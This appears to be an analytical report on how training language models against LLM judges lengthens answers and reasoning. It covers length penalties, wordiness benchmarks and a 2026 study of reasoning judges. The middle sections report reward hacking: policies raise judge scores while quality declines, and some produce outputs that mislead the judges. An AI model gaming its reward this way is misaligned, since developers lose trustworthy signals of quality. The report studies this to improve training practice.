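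Changes to the PPO stage had mixed results. Rescaling the reward kept WebGPT answers to 128 tokens, compared with 230 under ordinary training, and the shorter answers won 49% of comparisons with the longer ones. On RLCD, answers from the model trained with the rescaled reward won only 41%. A length penalty prevented the reward from improving on two of the three data sets.

These experiments used small models and weak reward models, and the strongest judges of 2026 are far better at recognizing good answers. The results are still a reason for caution about win rates, because a judge can rate a policy above its starting point when the policy has learned little except to elaborate.

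### When the policy also reasons

Many policies now write a reasoning trace before the answer the user sees. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* that training on a judge's scores can affect the two parts very differently. They trained Qwen3 base models on mathematics, science and ordinary chat prompts together. A verifier checked the mathematics and science answers, and a 72-billion-parameter generative reward model scored the chat answers from −5 to 5. With no length penalty, the chat answers grew rapidly while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length.

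The researchers added two penalties for chat prompts:

- **Answer compared with reasoning:** no penalty while the answer is up to 512 tokens longer than the reasoning. Beyond that, the penalty grows steadily and reaches −1 when the gap is 2,048 tokens.
- **Answer alone:** no penalty up to 1,024 tokens. Beyond that, the penalty is 0.00025 for every token in the answer, up to a maximum of about 1.

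The training code adds the two penalties, doubles the total and combines it with the judge's score. It does not penalize reasoning separately, and more reasoning can reduce the penalty. A 2,000-token answer loses 2.29 points after 500 tokens of reasoning, but only 1.00 after 1,500. The extra 1,000 tokens reduce the penalty by 1.29 points, whatever they contain.

With the penalties in place, the larger policy's reasoning on chat prompts kept growing while its answers leveled off. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as more deliberate thinking, but the formula would reward padded reasoning equally, so the growth alone doesn't support that interpretation. The answer penalty also jumps from 0 points at 1,024 tokens to 0.51 points at 1,025, although the researchers describe it as smooth.

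The penalties also weren't enough by themselves to control length. When the researchers trained the eight-billion-parameter policy on chat prompts alone, its reasoning and answers both grew abnormally long after about 50 steps, and they stopped the run at about 150. Mixing in problems with checkable answers made the growth gradual. A penalty that keeps length stable in mixed training may therefore not do so when the judge is the only source of reward.

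A judge can push a policy toward longer reasoning even if it has no preference for long text. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter policy to answer questions about recordings. Part of the reward comes from checking the policy's answers against known ones. For the other part, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a list of criteria for each question and checks the policy's reasoning against each criterion. Longer reasoning has more chances to satisfy a criterion, even if the judge checks each one perfectly.

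The method also updates the list during training, dropping any criterion that all the sampled traces satisfy or all of them fail and adding new ones based on where the traces differ. This keeps the reward informative as the policy improves, but it probably also keeps pushing the policy to write more, since there are always new criteria to satisfy.

Yu and colleagues counter this with a reward term of 1 − L/L_ref, where L is the length of the trace and L_ref is a reference length. GRPO removes the constant 1, which leaves a fixed penalty per token for both right and wrong answers. If the term had a weight of 0.2 and L_ref were 500 tokens, meeting a criterion that added 0.1 to the reward would raise the total reward only if it took fewer than 250 extra tokens.

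The researchers report that reasoning length stabilized without collapsing or growing indefinitely. Every task they trained the policy on had a correct answer, so the result may not carry over to essays or advice, where the judge's list might be the entire reward.

### How wordy assistants are

If training on preferences steadily lengthens answers, newer assistants should tend to be wordier. A benchmark by Borisov and colleagues, made up of prompts that need only a short reply, weakly supports this. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the least wordy of its 76 models, typically exceeding the minimal answer by 23 characters. GPT-5.2 exceeded it by 87 characters, or 90 with reasoning turned on, so reasoning barely changed the length of its visible reply.

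One prompt asked for the largest planet in the solar system. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only "Jupiter", while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 added correct but unrequested information about its diameter and how it compares with other planets.

Across the 57 models with known release dates, all from 2025 or earlier, the correlation between date and wordiness was 0.21. Release date accounts for about 4% of the variation, and a correlation of that size in so small a sample could easily be chance. The benchmark also doesn't show why a model is wordy, since developers may have trained it on human ratings, on a judge's scores or on text from another wordy model.

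### An experiment with the judge's reasoning length

None of this work varied how long the judge reasoned. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, published in March 2026, did so and then trained policies on the resulting judges. The experiment had three stages:

1. **Labels.** A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, acted as the reference judge. It scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9, after reasoning at high effort.
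2. **Judges.** The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the reference judge's traces and then went through GRPO, with a larger reward the closer their score was to the label.
3. **Policies.** They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO on each judge's scores for up to 1,200 steps. On 1,000 held-out prompts, they tracked the scores from both the training judge and the reference judge.

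To vary the length of the judge's reasoning, they had the reference judge write traces at low, medium and high effort, and trained an eight-billion-parameter judge on each set. Agreement with the reference judge is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, a measure on which 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give:

| Effort | Average trace | Agreement | Gain per extra 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
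| Low | 43 tokens | 79.88 | – |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 85.99 | 3.9 points |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.34 | 0.4 points |

The first 157 extra tokens added 6.1 points and the next 781 added 3.4, so the gain per token fell by about nine-tenths. The decline looks much smaller in proportional terms, because each step made the traces nearly five times as long, and the first removed 30% of the remaining disagreement while the second removed 24%.

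The judges differed in more than the length of their reasoning. The low-effort judge had about 125,000 training examples, while the other two had about 165,000. The researchers had discarded cases where the reference judge reached a different decision at lower effort, so the low-effort judge probably also saw fewer hard cases. The medium- and high-effort judges had almost the same amount of data, so their 3.4-point difference is a cleaner comparison. But the longer traces also differed in content, and the judge trained on them was imitating the same high-effort reasoning that had produced the test labels.

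A 14-billion-parameter judge that output only a score, without reasoning, reached 87.82, well above the low-effort reasoning judge, though it was also larger.

### How the policies fared

Nearly every policy learned to get close to the maximum score from the judge that trained it. The reference judge's scores were very different:

| Judge used in training | Agreement | The policies' scores from the reference judge |
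|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.82 | Rose, then fell |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with written criteria | 89.72 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 8B, no imitation stage | 85.99 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 8B, low effort | 79.88 | Declined more severely than with medium effort |
| Reasoning, 8B, medium effort | 85.99 | Better than low effort, worse than high on average |
| Reasoning, 8B, high effort | 89.34 | Kept rising |
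| Reasoning, 4B, high effort | 85.94 | Kept rising |

A policy is *reward hacking* when its reward keeps rising while the quality the reward is supposed to measure gets worse. This happened with non-reasoning judges of every size. A larger judge delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

With high-effort judges, by contrast, the policies' scores from the reference judge improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose quickly. The high scores under reasoning judges came partly from outputs that misled the judges, including the reference judge and another model that had played no part in training. The rising scores in the table are therefore not evidence that people would have found the answers better.

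A judge's agreement with the reference judge did not predict how well the policies trained with it performed. The small reasoning judge had lower agreement than the large non-reasoning one (85.94 against 87.82), yet its policies scored far better. Giving the non-reasoning judge criteria written by the reference judge raised its agreement to 89.72, slightly above the best reasoning judge, but its policies still declined.

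The test set for agreement had 738 answers from ordinary models, whereas a policy in training produces its own answers and moves toward whatever the judge overrates. If one answer in 10,000 is of a kind the judge wrongly gives a 9, a set of 738 has only a 7% chance of containing even one, and one would hardly change the agreement score. Training over 1,200 steps samples more than 1.2 million answers, so the policy would produce about 120 of this kind even if they stayed equally rare. Each one gets a high advantage, which makes similar answers more likely.

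This explains why a test on fixed answers can miss the problem, but not why the high-effort judges did better. They may be harder to fool, or they may share the reference judge's weaknesses because they learned to reason like it. If they share its weaknesses, a policy that exploited one of them would also earn high scores from the reference judge. The results without the imitation stage fit this second explanation, because those judges reasoned but hadn't copied the reference judge's traces, and the reference judge's scores for their policies declined. Longer traces also contain more of the reference judge's reasoning to copy, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of length from the benefit of similarity to the reference judge.

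The researchers could check this with a different evaluator by having people score the policies trained with the low-, medium- and high-effort judges at several points in training. If the policies trained with the high-effort judge still did better, that would be much stronger evidence that the judge's longer reasoning makes it a better source of reward.

### What the judge's reasoning costs in training

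Training a policy on a judge's scores requires new verdicts at every step, whereas a benchmark requires each verdict only once. For a prompt with eight sampled answers, the high-effort judge writes about 7,900 tokens, compared with 1,600 at medium effort and 350 at low effort. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports using as many machines to run the reasoning judge as to train the policy, with a full run taking about 120 hours.

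Pairwise judges require more computation because eight answers make 28 pairs to compare. The researchers tested pairwise judging with an eight-billion-parameter model, using each answer's share of wins within its group as its reward. Reasoning raised the judge's accuracy from 90.0% to 94.8%, and the policies followed the same pattern as before, but training took about six times as long as with single scores. A small gain in accuracy from longer traces therefore has to justify a large and repeated increase in computation.

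### Whether a long-reasoning judge makes its policies wordy

A policy normally learns only from the judge's scores, not from its reasoning. Two judges that gave every answer the same score would produce the same updates, even if one wrote 900 tokens of reasoning and the other wrote 40. A judge's long reasoning can therefore make a policy wordier only by changing which answers score well, unless the developer also trains the policy on the judge's text or uses one model for both jobs.

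Reasoning can raise or lower those scores, as the opposite results of the Qwen3 experiment and Soumik's tests showed. A judge that checks whether each paragraph adds anything should discourage padding, but one that works through a long list of merits may find more to credit in a long answer.

The March 2026 study offers only indirect evidence. Its judge prompt lists giving more than the user asked for as a fault, which should discourage padding, but also lists level of detail as a consideration. The researchers tested two policies trained on reasoning judges on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that can correct for style. On creative writing, the correction lowered the score of the policy trained with the pairwise judge from 99.2% to 90.8%, but raised the score of the policy trained with the single-score judge from 85.6% to 89.6%. Both judges reasoned before deciding, so reasoning doesn't seem to push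 style in one consistent direction. The scores are also a poor measure of wordiness because they reflect formatting and the outputs that misled judges.

A direct test could reuse the study's design. The developer would train the same policy on a non-reasoning judge and on low-, medium- and high-effort judges, with the same prompts, token limit and number of steps. They would record the policy's output length throughout. All the judges should have the same training examples, to remove the difference in data size. Some test prompts should need only a short reply, so that extra length is clearly unnecessary.

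Before training any policy, the developer can get an early indication of how much each judge would lengthen answers. Each judge scores several answers per prompt from the untrained policy, and the developer calculates the correlation between score and length among the answers to each prompt. In the simple model above, a correlation of 0.05 would lengthen answers by 60 tokens over 1,200 updates, and a correlation of 0.15 would lengthen them by 180. The developer can then use pairs of answers that differ only in padding to measure how much of the correlation is bias. If the policy reasons before it answers, the developer should track the lengths of the reasoning and the answer separately, because a stable total could hide answers that are growing while the reasoning shrinks.
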